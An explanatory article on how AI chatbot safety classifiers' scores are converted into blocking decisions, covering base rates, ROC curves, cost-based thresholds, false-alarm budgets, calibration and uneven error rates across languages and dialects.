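# How AI safety systems choose thresholds and actions once a classifier has scored content

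## Detectors, scores, thresholds and actions

Companies that run AI chatbots screen what people type and what the models write back. A detector, usually a smaller AI model trained for the job, gives each message a score that rises with the likelihood that the message is harmful. A rule then turns the score into an action. The system may let the message through, keep a record of it, warn the user, send the request to a weaker model, block it or pass it to a person. Most rules use a threshold, the score at which the action changes. The whole process from message to action is called a safety pipeline.

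Users see the pipeline as a single filter, but its parts fail in different ways. Developers need to build a better detector if the current one cannot tell a chemistry student from a poisoner, but they only need to raise the threshold if the detector gives the poisoner a higher score and the system still blocks both.

### One message through a pipeline

Suppose a user types, "How do I open a padlock without the key?" The user may have lost a key or may want to break into someone else's shed, but the detector's only input is the text. It computes a score of 0.42 for the category of advice on illegal acts. The company has set its blocking threshold at 0.40, so the pipeline blocks the message, shows the user a short notice, and logs the score, the threshold and the action. If the threshold had been 0.50, the message would have reached the model and the user would have received an answer.

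The score is an estimate of fact, so evidence can show that it is wrong. A score of 0.42 means a 42% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated. The threshold and the action are policy choices. Testing can't determine how many locked-out shed owners the company should turn away to stop one burglar, because that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The log records facts, but somebody chooses which facts to keep, and nobody can count the mistakes later without them.

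Some policy is built into the detector itself, because somebody has to define "unsafe" before anyone can label the training examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives that definition as text. It infers the boundary from thousands of examples that people labelled under the definition. The padlock score therefore estimates whether the message fits a category that the detector's makers defined.

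*Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free detection service for developers, includes the result for a single frame of a war film, which scored 0.86 for violence and was marked "flagged". The flag is correct because the category covers any depiction of violence, but a film archive would still have to decide whether to hide the picture. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores "as signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that a model's polite refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

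### Counting the mistakes

A request is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the detector's current threshold flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
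| **Harmless** | about 1,000 (false positives, or false alarms) | about 998,900 (true negatives) | 999,900 |
| **Total** | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Each of the usual measures is one cell of this table divided by a total:

- The **false positive rate** belongs to the harmless row: 1,000 of 999,900, or 0.1%.
- The **false negative rate** belongs to the harmful row: 5 of 100, or 5%.
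- **Precision**, the share of flags that are correct, belongs to the flagged column: 95 of 1,095, or 8.7%.
- The **base rate**, the share of all traffic that really is harmful, belongs to the column of totals: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

When harmless requests outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one, a detector that classifies 95% of harmful requests and 99.9% of harmless ones correctly is wrong in more than nine flags out of ten. For every harmful request, it wrongly flags about ten harmless ones. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector is right about 99.9% of requests, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99%.

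Bayes' theorem gives the general relation. With base rate *b*, share of harmful requests caught *d*, and false positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Raising *d* from 0.95 to 1 increases precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting *f* to a tenth of its value increases it to 49%. Precision also rises with the base rate. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, about 49% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

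Stefan Axelsson (2000) made the same point about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be genuine. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the rate in the example above, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Several of the systems whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the scenario allowed. The intrusion figure was an assumption, as Axelsson acknowledged, and so is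 the 100 in a million used here.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that its production-grade classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million. This is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system flags, so it includes both correct and mistaken refusals. If the base rate were 100 in a million, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes, however good the classifiers were.

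The false positive rate depends on which harmless requests people send. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes, small detectors that work from a language model's internal activations. With thresholds carried over from other data, the main probes blocked most of the harmless requests that the researchers had matched to harmful ones. A low false positive rate on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones, and even the reference probes blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests. These requests were deliberately hard cases, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Still, a company that measures a false positive rate of 0.1% across all its users may have a much higher rate for the toxicologists among them.

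### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

The separation of detection from decision comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for picking out a faint signal from noise. David Green and John Swets set it out in a 1966 textbook. In a typical experiment, a listener hears bursts of noise, some containing a faint tone, and says "yes" or "no" after each. Acoustics Today (2021) describes two listeners with equally good hearing, a conservative one who hesitates to report a tone and a liberal one who reports it readily. The conservative listener has fewer hits but also fewer false alarms, so counting only hits would make the liberal listener's hearing seem better. The theory therefore measures sensitivity (how well the listener tells signal from noise) separately from bias (how readily the listener says "yes").

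A safety detector has a sensitivity, and the threshold sets its bias. The standard way to show both is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the false positive rate, with one point for every possible threshold. At one end, the threshold is so high that nothing gets flagged, and both rates are zero. At the other end, the pipeline flags everything, so it catches all the harm but also blocks every harmless user. Axelsson's example of a rule near that end is to call everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer. A detector that flagged at random would fall on the straight diagonal between the two ends, while a useful detector's curve is well above it.

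Changing the threshold moves the pipeline to a different point on the same curve. A better detector has a different curve, closer to the corner where it catches everything and raises no false alarms. The table below continues the example of 1,000,000 requests with 100 harmful ones. It uses the textbook assumption that, on a suitable scale, the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, though real scores seldom fit this pattern neatly. The centres of the bell curves are 4.7 standard deviations apart for the original detector and 5.5 for the better one.

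| Detector and threshold | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, lower threshold | 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Original, as before | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Original, higher threshold | 0.01% | 85 | 100 | 46% |
| Better detector | 0.006% | 95 | 58 | 62% |

The first three rows are points on one curve, along which reducing false alarms increases misses, and vice versa. Removing 900 false alarms adds ten misses. The last row is off that curve. It has the same 95 catches as the original but 58 false alarms instead of 1,000, a result that no setting of the original threshold can produce.

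Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the base rate or on how serious each kind of mistake is, so researchers can draw the curve before they know either. Provost and Fawcett used this property in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* to build a method for comparing classifiers when both are uncertain. They draw the outer boundary around all the candidates' curves. A classifier whose curve lies wholly inside that boundary is never the best choice, however serious each kind of mistake turns out to be.

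Developers sometimes publish a single figure that sums up a detector's performance over all thresholds. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under a curve that plots precision against the share of harmful items caught, where a perfect detector would score 1. In tests made at the model's release in 2024, the figures ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer who uses one threshold for every category will get very uneven results, but developers can't tell from these figures where to set any threshold.

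Tests on language-model filters show the same tradeoff. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the threshold of Jev, a detector that screened prompts before a model answered them. Stricter settings let fewer harmful prompts through but turned away more legitimate ones. How much the setting mattered depended on the prompts. At almost every threshold, the model answered few of the bluntly harmful requests in AdvBench. But as the threshold rose, it answered a substantially larger share of the harmful prompts in XSTest, which were written as close contrasts to innocent questions. A team that tested only on AdvBench could easily have concluded that its threshold hardly mattered.

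The study also found that the best threshold for the same detector depended on what was measured. Jev labelled harmful prompts best at 0.60, judged by a score that combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught. The full pipeline did best at 0.74, judged by its final decisions on both harmful and harmless prompts. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used detectors, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, did best at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the customary 0.5. A third model, Gemma 3 27B, which had no special training as a detector, flagged too much at every threshold, and changing the threshold made almost no difference.

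Some companies openly state how they want to trade missed detections against false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for the model Claude Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Anthropic expected the false alarms to frustrate users. It accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely, a decision people can disagree with even if they accept the classifiers' scores.

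### Why companies keep the two apart

One practical reason to separate scores from thresholds and actions is that a single detector can then serve many products, such as a children's tutor and a crime-fiction editor. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes this setup for businesses that build on its cloud service. The same classifiers sort every customer's content into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. By default, the service blocks content rated medium or high. Each customer can make the threshold stricter or looser, separately for users' prompts and the model's output, and can override it for a single request. Customers with Microsoft's approval can choose "annotate only", which returns the classifiers' findings without blocking anything.

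The action can vary as much as the threshold. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps rerun it on a less capable Claude model by default. If the user has turned that setting off, the conversation pauses instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Developers who use the model through its API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. They can accept Anthropic's recommended substitute or name up to three of their own, according to the company's *Refusals and fallback*.

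The other reason is that developers can change policy by editing a threshold in a settings file, without the labelled data and time needed to retrain a detector. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle both images and text. The paper uses a threshold of 0.4 to keep false refusals low, and notes that others can choose a different balance without changing the model or the detector. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) builds the same idea into its design, with one part for interpreting the text and another for deciding what the product should block.

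Changing the threshold can make a traditional classifier stricter or more lenient about the category of harm it learned, but cannot teach it a new category. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, and later wanted to allow everyday health and classroom questions while still stopping dual-use research, meaning work that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this required the company to rewrite the classifier's rules, produce new training data and retrain the classifier. Biology-related switches to a weaker model then fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

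OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy as input along with the content, so a developer can change what counts as harmful by editing the policy, without retraining the model. The same model can screen for posts about cheating on a gaming forum and for fake reviews on a shopping site. This approach is slower and takes more computing power, and OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

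Changes to the detector can also alter the policy's results. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating when it does. The padlock question that scored 0.42 might score 0.35 after an upgrade and fall below a threshold that hadn't changed.

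## Choosing a threshold when misses and false alarms cost different amounts

Whether the padlock threshold should be 0.40 or 0.50 depends on how much worse it is to help a burglar than to turn away someone who has lost a key.

### The cost rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. An action's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

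Call the probability of harm *p*, the cost of a miss C_FN and the cost of a false alarm C_FP, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing a request is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Blocking is at least as cheap as allowing when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

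and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a miss costs 100 and a false block costs 5. The threshold is then 5/105, or about 0.048. If a request has a 10% chance of being harmful, allowing it costs 10 on average and blocking it costs 4.5, so the pipeline should block it, even though nine out of ten such requests are harmless. At a 2% chance of harm, allowing costs 2 and blocking costs 4.9, so the pipeline should allow it.

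The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Weighting the two mistakes 20 and 1 gives the same threshold as weighting them 100 and 5, and the customary threshold of 0.5 is right only if both are equally bad.

The ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%.

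For a chatbot, the stakes depend mainly on the subject. Helping someone pick a lock does less damage than helping someone make a nerve agent, so they need different thresholds. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a family of open-weight detectors, has a separate threshold for each category of harm. Its developers tuned the high-risk categories to catch more harmful content and the categories with many legitimate uses to raise fewer false alarms.

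Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. A company might count the lost answer as a cost of blocking a harmless user and count the same answer again as a benefit of allowing the request. This double counting raises the cost of a false alarm from 5 to 10 and the threshold from 0.048 to 0.091.

### Limits instead of prices

Elkan's rule requires a number for how bad each kind of mistake is and a reliable estimate of the probability of harm. A company that lacks either can instead limit how often it makes one kind of mistake.

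One option is for the company to decide what share of harmless requests it is willing to block, then use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit, so that it catches as much harm as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it in the 1930s for testing hypotheses. Setting the threshold this way requires only a sample of harmless requests, so the company doesn't need to know how common harm is.

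A false-alarm budget suits teams with limited reviewer time. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. The analysts receive about 500 legitimate emails a day at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 750 at 1.5%.

A threshold that meets the false-alarm budget on one sample can exceed it on the next. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email in a large public collection was phishing. They tuned a threshold to flag 1% of legitimate emails in one sample, but it flagged 4.0% of those in the test set. They then tried conformal calibration, which flags a new email only if at most 19 of 2,000 emails known to be legitimate score as high or higher. This cut false alarms to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

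The method guarantees the false positive rate only while new legitimate emails resemble the 2,000 in the sample, and it doesn't guarantee how many bad emails the system catches. GPT-4o returned only ten different scores, so there were few possible thresholds. The selected threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56.4% of bad ones. Averaging three runs produced 105 different scores and raised the catch rate to 73.2% and the false positive rate to 0.5%.

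A company that worries more about misses can cap the miss rate and then let through as much harmless traffic as possible. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this idea to general-purpose models that act as detectors but have no adjustable threshold. The method repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions to find a version that passes the most harmless traffic while, with high probability, keeping the miss rate below the cap.

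A risk budget limits the share of allowed items that are harmful. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) proposes it for automatic systems that can't pass hard cases to a person. The method tests a series of thresholds on a labelled sample, in an order fixed beforehand. For each threshold, it counts the items that the system would allow and how many of those are harmful. It then calculates how likely a harmful count that low would be if the true share of harmful items were at the limit. If the probability is 10% or less, the threshold passes and the method tests the next one. It stops at the first failure and picks the most permissive threshold that passed. If none passed, the system blocks everything.

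Messoudi and Mansar compared the certified method with two simpler ones on six datasets, with budgets from 5% to 50%. Setting the threshold equal to the budget, which would work if the scores were true probabilities, exceeded the budget in 42.0% of the settings where they could measure the result. Picking a threshold that met the budget on the sample exceeded it in 51.7%. The certified method exceeded it in 7.8%, but found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 settings. At the 5% budget, it found one in 10 of 47 settings.

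These budgets don't carry over to a chatbot's ordinary traffic. Between 44% and 67% of the test items belonged to the class the system was supposed to catch. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a company could allow everything and still be far below a 5% budget. A useful budget has to be well below the base rate, which requires a much larger labelled sample. Even if none of the allowed items in the sample are harmful, certifying a 5% budget takes 45 allowed items, while certifying a budget of 1 in 100,000 takes about 230,000.

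The three approaches can lead to very different thresholds for the same detector. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that the detector can run at thresholds that flag 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of harmless requests. The limits in this table are arbitrary, and the last column uses the costs of 100 and 5.

| Rule | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Total cost |
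|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | 100 | 15 | 2,000 |
| Flag at most 0.1% of harmless requests | 1,000 | 5 | 5,500 |
| At most 2 in 1,000,000 allowed requests harmful | 10,000 | 1 | 50,100 |

Minimising expected cost produces the fewest false alarms in this example, even though it means blocking requests at a 4.8% chance of harm. Harm is so rare here that few harmless requests look even 4.8% likely to be harmful. The 4.8% applies only to the weakest case the pipeline blocks. Most blocked requests are well above it, and nearly half of them are harmful.

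A company could reasonably choose the last row if it thinks a miss is much worse than 20 false alarms.

### What Google DeepMind's weights imply

Google DeepMind has published the weights that its researchers used when setting thresholds for misuse detectors on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates, with these weights:

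- 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic
- 5 for the false negative rate on attacks
- 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened

The weight of 2 had no effect on the thresholds because the researchers set them using only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight mattered only when they scored the finished probes on test data.

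The other two weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. But they multiply rates, and 1% of harmless requests is a far larger number than 1% of attacks. To find the price of a single mistake, write out the total cost of *N* requests with base rate *b*:

total cost = C_FN × *N* × *b* × (false negative rate) + C_FP × *N* × (1 − *b*) × (false positive rate)

Minimising this total gives the same threshold as the weights of 5 and 50 if the multipliers of the two rates are also in the ratio 5 to 50. Solving for the costs gives

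C_FN / C_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

If we assume for illustration that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio is 0.1 × 9,999, so one miss counts about as much as 1,000 false alarms. The ratio changes with the base rate, from about 100 if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful to about 10,000 if 1 in 100,000 is. The weights would match the ratio of 20 used above only if about 1 request in 200 were harmful.

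Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes had "extremely high false negative rates". For the type of probe that they selected for further experiments, the share of short attacks missed fell from 16.7% to 8.6%, while false alarms on ordinary coding prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. (The weights also determined which of 100 trained versions they kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.)

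With 100 attacks in a million requests, the change would catch about 8 more attacks and cause about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 600 false alarms per extra attack caught. That is too many under the original weight, which implies that a miss is about as bad as 200 false alarms, but acceptable under the new weight, which implies that a miss is as bad as 1,000.

The researchers also tried hard limits on the false positive rate, as in the Neyman–Pearson approach, but found the results too confusing because the metric jumped whenever a probe crossed the limit.

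### Whether a catastrophe can have a price

Many people object to putting a number on how bad the worst outcomes are. If a chatbot helped someone release a pathogen, thousands of people might die, and it seems absurd, or even indecent, to say how many refused homework questions would be equally bad.

The rule doesn't require costs to be measured in money, which answers part of this objection. "Costs are not necessarily monetary," Elkan wrote, and gave wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a company just has to decide how many harmless users it would turn away to stop one harmful request.

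The main reply is that a company can't avoid having a ratio by refusing to name one. Any threshold *t* implies a price:

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − *t*) / *t*

The company in the padlock example blocks at 0.40. If its scores are true probabilities, it is acting as though helping one burglar were only 1.5 times as bad as turning away one person without a key. The staff who chose 0.40 may never have thought of it that way, and might change the threshold if they did. A threshold of 0.001 implies that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating a miss as infinitely bad would mean a threshold of zero. The pipeline would then block every request with any chance of harm, which would make the chatbot useless.

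The expected harm from a miss is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe, because most harmful requests that get through don't lead to one. Suppose one missed request in a million leads to a disaster a billion times as bad as a false alarm. That risk adds the equivalent of 1,000 false alarms to the expected harm from each miss.

However, nobody knows whether the chance is one in a million or one in a thousand, and at one in a thousand the disaster would add the equivalent of a million false alarms. Some moral philosophers also reject adding up harms this way, because it implies that enough small annoyances can outweigh a death. A company that agrees with them could cap its miss rate instead, but any cap above zero still implies that avoiding enough false alarms can justify a miss.

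The objection is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of how bad a miss is, but it does little to justify skipping the estimate. People can debate whether a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms or 2,000 much more easily than they can debate a score of 0.40. When Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, it implicitly treated a miss as equal to more false alarms than before.

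### Comparing thresholds when people disagree about costs

Doctors have a similar problem. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of cancer reaches 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, but a worried patient may want one at 5%. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 so that doctors could compare tests without first settling on one ratio. For a group of *n* patients and a threshold probability *t*, the method calculates

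net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / *n*

The factor *t* / (1 − *t*) is the harm of a false positive as a fraction of the harm of a miss. Researchers plot the net benefit of each test, of treating everyone and of treating no one over the range of *t* that reasonable people might choose. If one test has the highest curve over the whole range, they can recommend it to people who disagree about how harmful each error is.

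The same calculation can compare fixed settings of a chatbot's filter. The table below uses the earlier detector, with 100 harmful requests in 1,000,000. Each entry is the number of harmful requests caught minus the number of false alarms, after converting false alarms to the same unit at the rate in the column heading.

| Share of harmless requests flagged | Miss = 20 false alarms | Miss = 1,000 | Miss = 10,000 |
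|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 0.1% | 45 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| 1% | −401 | 89.0 | 98.0 |
| All (block everything) | −49,895 | −900 | 0 |

Moving from the 0.01% setting to the 0.1% setting catches 10 more harmful requests and adds 900 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 90 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from there to the 1% setting catches 4 more harmful requests and adds 9,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 2,250 times as bad. If one colleague thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 2,000 times as bad, both should choose the 0.1% setting. Blocking everything would be best only if a miss were more than about 990,000 times as bad.

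These break-even points depend on the base rate and would fall to about 9 and 225 if harmful requests were ten times as common. A company that doesn't know how much of its traffic is harmful would have to repeat the calculation for several base rates.

The method is less helpful when two curves cross within the plausible range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in this tradition have avoided measuring the area under the curve, so they have no overall ranking in such cases. The paper proposes averaging the cost-weighted performance over a bounded range of base rates. This produces a ranking, but someone still has to choose the range, and the option that is best on average may perform poorly at either end.

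### Who pays for each mistake

The company chooses the threshold, but its classifier's mistakes mostly harm other people. Misses mainly hurt people outside the conversation, such as the owner of a burgled shed, who will probably never find out that a chatbot was involved. False alarms hurt users, who notice immediately and can complain or switch to a competitor. The company is therefore likely to hear much more about false alarms than about misses, at least until a miss makes the news.

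False alarms also affect some users more than others. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. At those rates, a security engineer who asks 50 such questions a week would get about three false alarms a week, while a programmer who sends 50 ordinary prompts a week would get about one every three weeks. The researchers considered occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable.

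Language can have a similar effect, because a detector may give harmless messages higher scores in one language than in another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. Their harmless examples were deliberately difficult and included sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. One classifier's typical score for these harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. They also tested it on hateful sentences that contained no slurs or swearing. At a threshold of 0.5, its errors were:

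| | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| French | 42% | 54% |
| Portuguese | 58% | 25% |

So the same threshold left French speakers less protected and silenced Portuguese speakers more. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems, but the models and test sentences are public, so others can check the results.

Looking only at false positives can make a badly served group seem well treated. The larger Qwen3Guard model flagged 20% of harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin script, the lowest rate among the eleven languages, compared with 26% in English. But it missed 77% of hateful sentences in Hindi written in that script, compared with 9% in English.

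HaloGuard reported the opposite problem. Its smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts in English, but 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi and Bengali and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. A company that tested the model only in English would not know that it flags about two thirds of safe prompts in those languages.

The dialect a prompt is written in can also affect its score. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for image generators on prompts that a language model had rewritten in five English dialects. One filter scored a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it at 0.07 in Standard American English and 0.69 in African American English. At its fixed threshold of 0.5, the filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Indian English made almost no difference,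 and Jamaican English lowered the rate.

OpenAI's moderation service made a different error, catching 3 to 5 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts in African American and Jamaican English. Real speakers might write differently from the language model, but Kim and colleagues checked that translating the prompts back preserved their meaning and that random typos didn't explain the results.

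An overall budget for false alarms doesn't prevent one group from getting more of them than another. If a tenth of harmless requests come from speakers of one dialect, a filter could block 10% of their harmless requests and none of anyone else's, and still meet a 1% budget. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover fairness between subgroups.

Companies could set a separate threshold for each language, but this can't make up for a detector that is less accurate in some languages. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests form bell curves 4.7 standard deviations apart in English, but only 3 apart in another language. If the company holds false alarms at 0.1% in both, it catches 95% of harmful requests in English and 46% in the other language. If it sets the thresholds to catch 95% in both, it blocks nearly 9% of harmless requests in the other language.

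Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found a gap of this kind outside safety filtering. They gave three models commands for a voice assistant in 51 languages. The system acted on a command if the model was at least 90% confident of its meaning, and otherwise passed it to a person. When a model understood a command correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. For example, one model correctly recognised a question about the time with 98% confidence in English but 52% in Swahili. Even after Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for the same 5% error rate, the system automatically handled a larger share of English commands than of commands in other languages, by 17 to 19 percentage points.

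Changing the input or the detector worked better. Translating the commands into English reduced the gap at the 90% threshold to about one percentage point. Kim and colleagues retrained one of the image filters on equal numbers of examples from each variety of English and report that this removed its bias against dialects.

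## Whether a score can be read as a probability

The cost rule requires the probability that a request is harmful, but a detector produces a score. Scores usually run from 0 to 1, but that doesn't make them probabilities, because a developer can rescale any number to fit that range. A detector is calibrated if about 30% of the items it scores 0.3 are harmful, about 90% of the items it scores 0.9 are, and so on. A company can put the score straight into the rule only if the detector is calibrated.

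### The case for complete separation

A calibrated score of 0.1 means that a request has a 10% chance of being harmful. A company that gives a miss a weight of 100 and a false alarm a weight of 5, as in the earlier example, should block the request. A crime-fiction site that gives both mistakes a weight of 5 should allow it. Because both can use the same score, developers can, on this argument, finish the detector before anyone decides how to weight the mistakes.

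*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives, whatever the losses from different decisions. The first, "no surprises", is that the average loss a company expects from the scores equals its actual average loss. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of turning the scores into actions would have led to a lower average loss.

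"No regrets" applies only to comparisons among rules that use the score alone. Suppose 1,000 requests score 0.04, and half are about coding and half about chemistry. If 5 of the coding requests and 35 of the chemistry requests are harmful, then 4% of the group is harmful and the score is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.048, the company allows everything, for a total loss of 40 × 100 = 4,000. Blocking only the chemistry requests would have reduced the loss to 2,825. But the detector gave both kinds of request the same score, so a rule that uses only the score can't block one kind and allow the other.

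A calibrated detector can be useless. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a program that gives every request a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Omnipredictors

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, worked out what a score needs besides calibration to serve many different costs. They compare a predictor *f* with a class *C* of rival decision rules, over a family of loss functions (formulas that say how costly each action is in each case). The predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the family, there is a simple function *k* that turns its scores into actions so that

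average loss of *k*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ average loss of the best rule in *C* + a small error

The function *k* depends on the loss but needs no further data. It is essentially the rule a company would use if the scores were true probabilities.

One of the paper's examples shows that ordinary training doesn't produce such a predictor. Each item has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its chance of being positive is *x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂). In a request, *x*₁ could represent the amount of suspicious wording and *x*₂ the amount of innocent context. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best rule is to block when *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the best rule becomes to block when 4*x*₁ is larger than *x*₂.

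A simple linear detector trained for equal costs would learn the score *x*₁ − *x*₂. On a graph of the two features, changing its threshold moves the dividing line without changing its slope, but the new costs require a different slope. Recalibrating it doesn't help either, because requests that had the same score before still have the same score afterwards.

*Omnipredictors* solves this problem with multicalibration, which computer scientists developed to prevent unfair treatment of subgroups. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. If the groups included subjects, the coding and chemistry requests above would have received scores of about 0.01 and 0.07. If they included languages, a score of 0.3 would mean a 30% probability in both French and Portuguese. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated for a class of rules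 is an omnipredictor for that class, over all convex loss functions that meet some mild conditions. Convex losses include any fixed penalties for misses and false alarms.

The guarantee holds only relative to the rules in the class, so if none of them can recognise a request for poison disguised as a recipe, the omnipredictor may miss it too. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to rules made by putting thresholds on members of the class. It also assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the training data, whereas attackers look for requests that the developers didn't anticipate.

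### How well calibrated safety detectors are

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a detector's decisions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability the detector assigns to its own answer. In each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. If the average confidence in a bin is 95% but only 80% of the answers are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of decisions in it.

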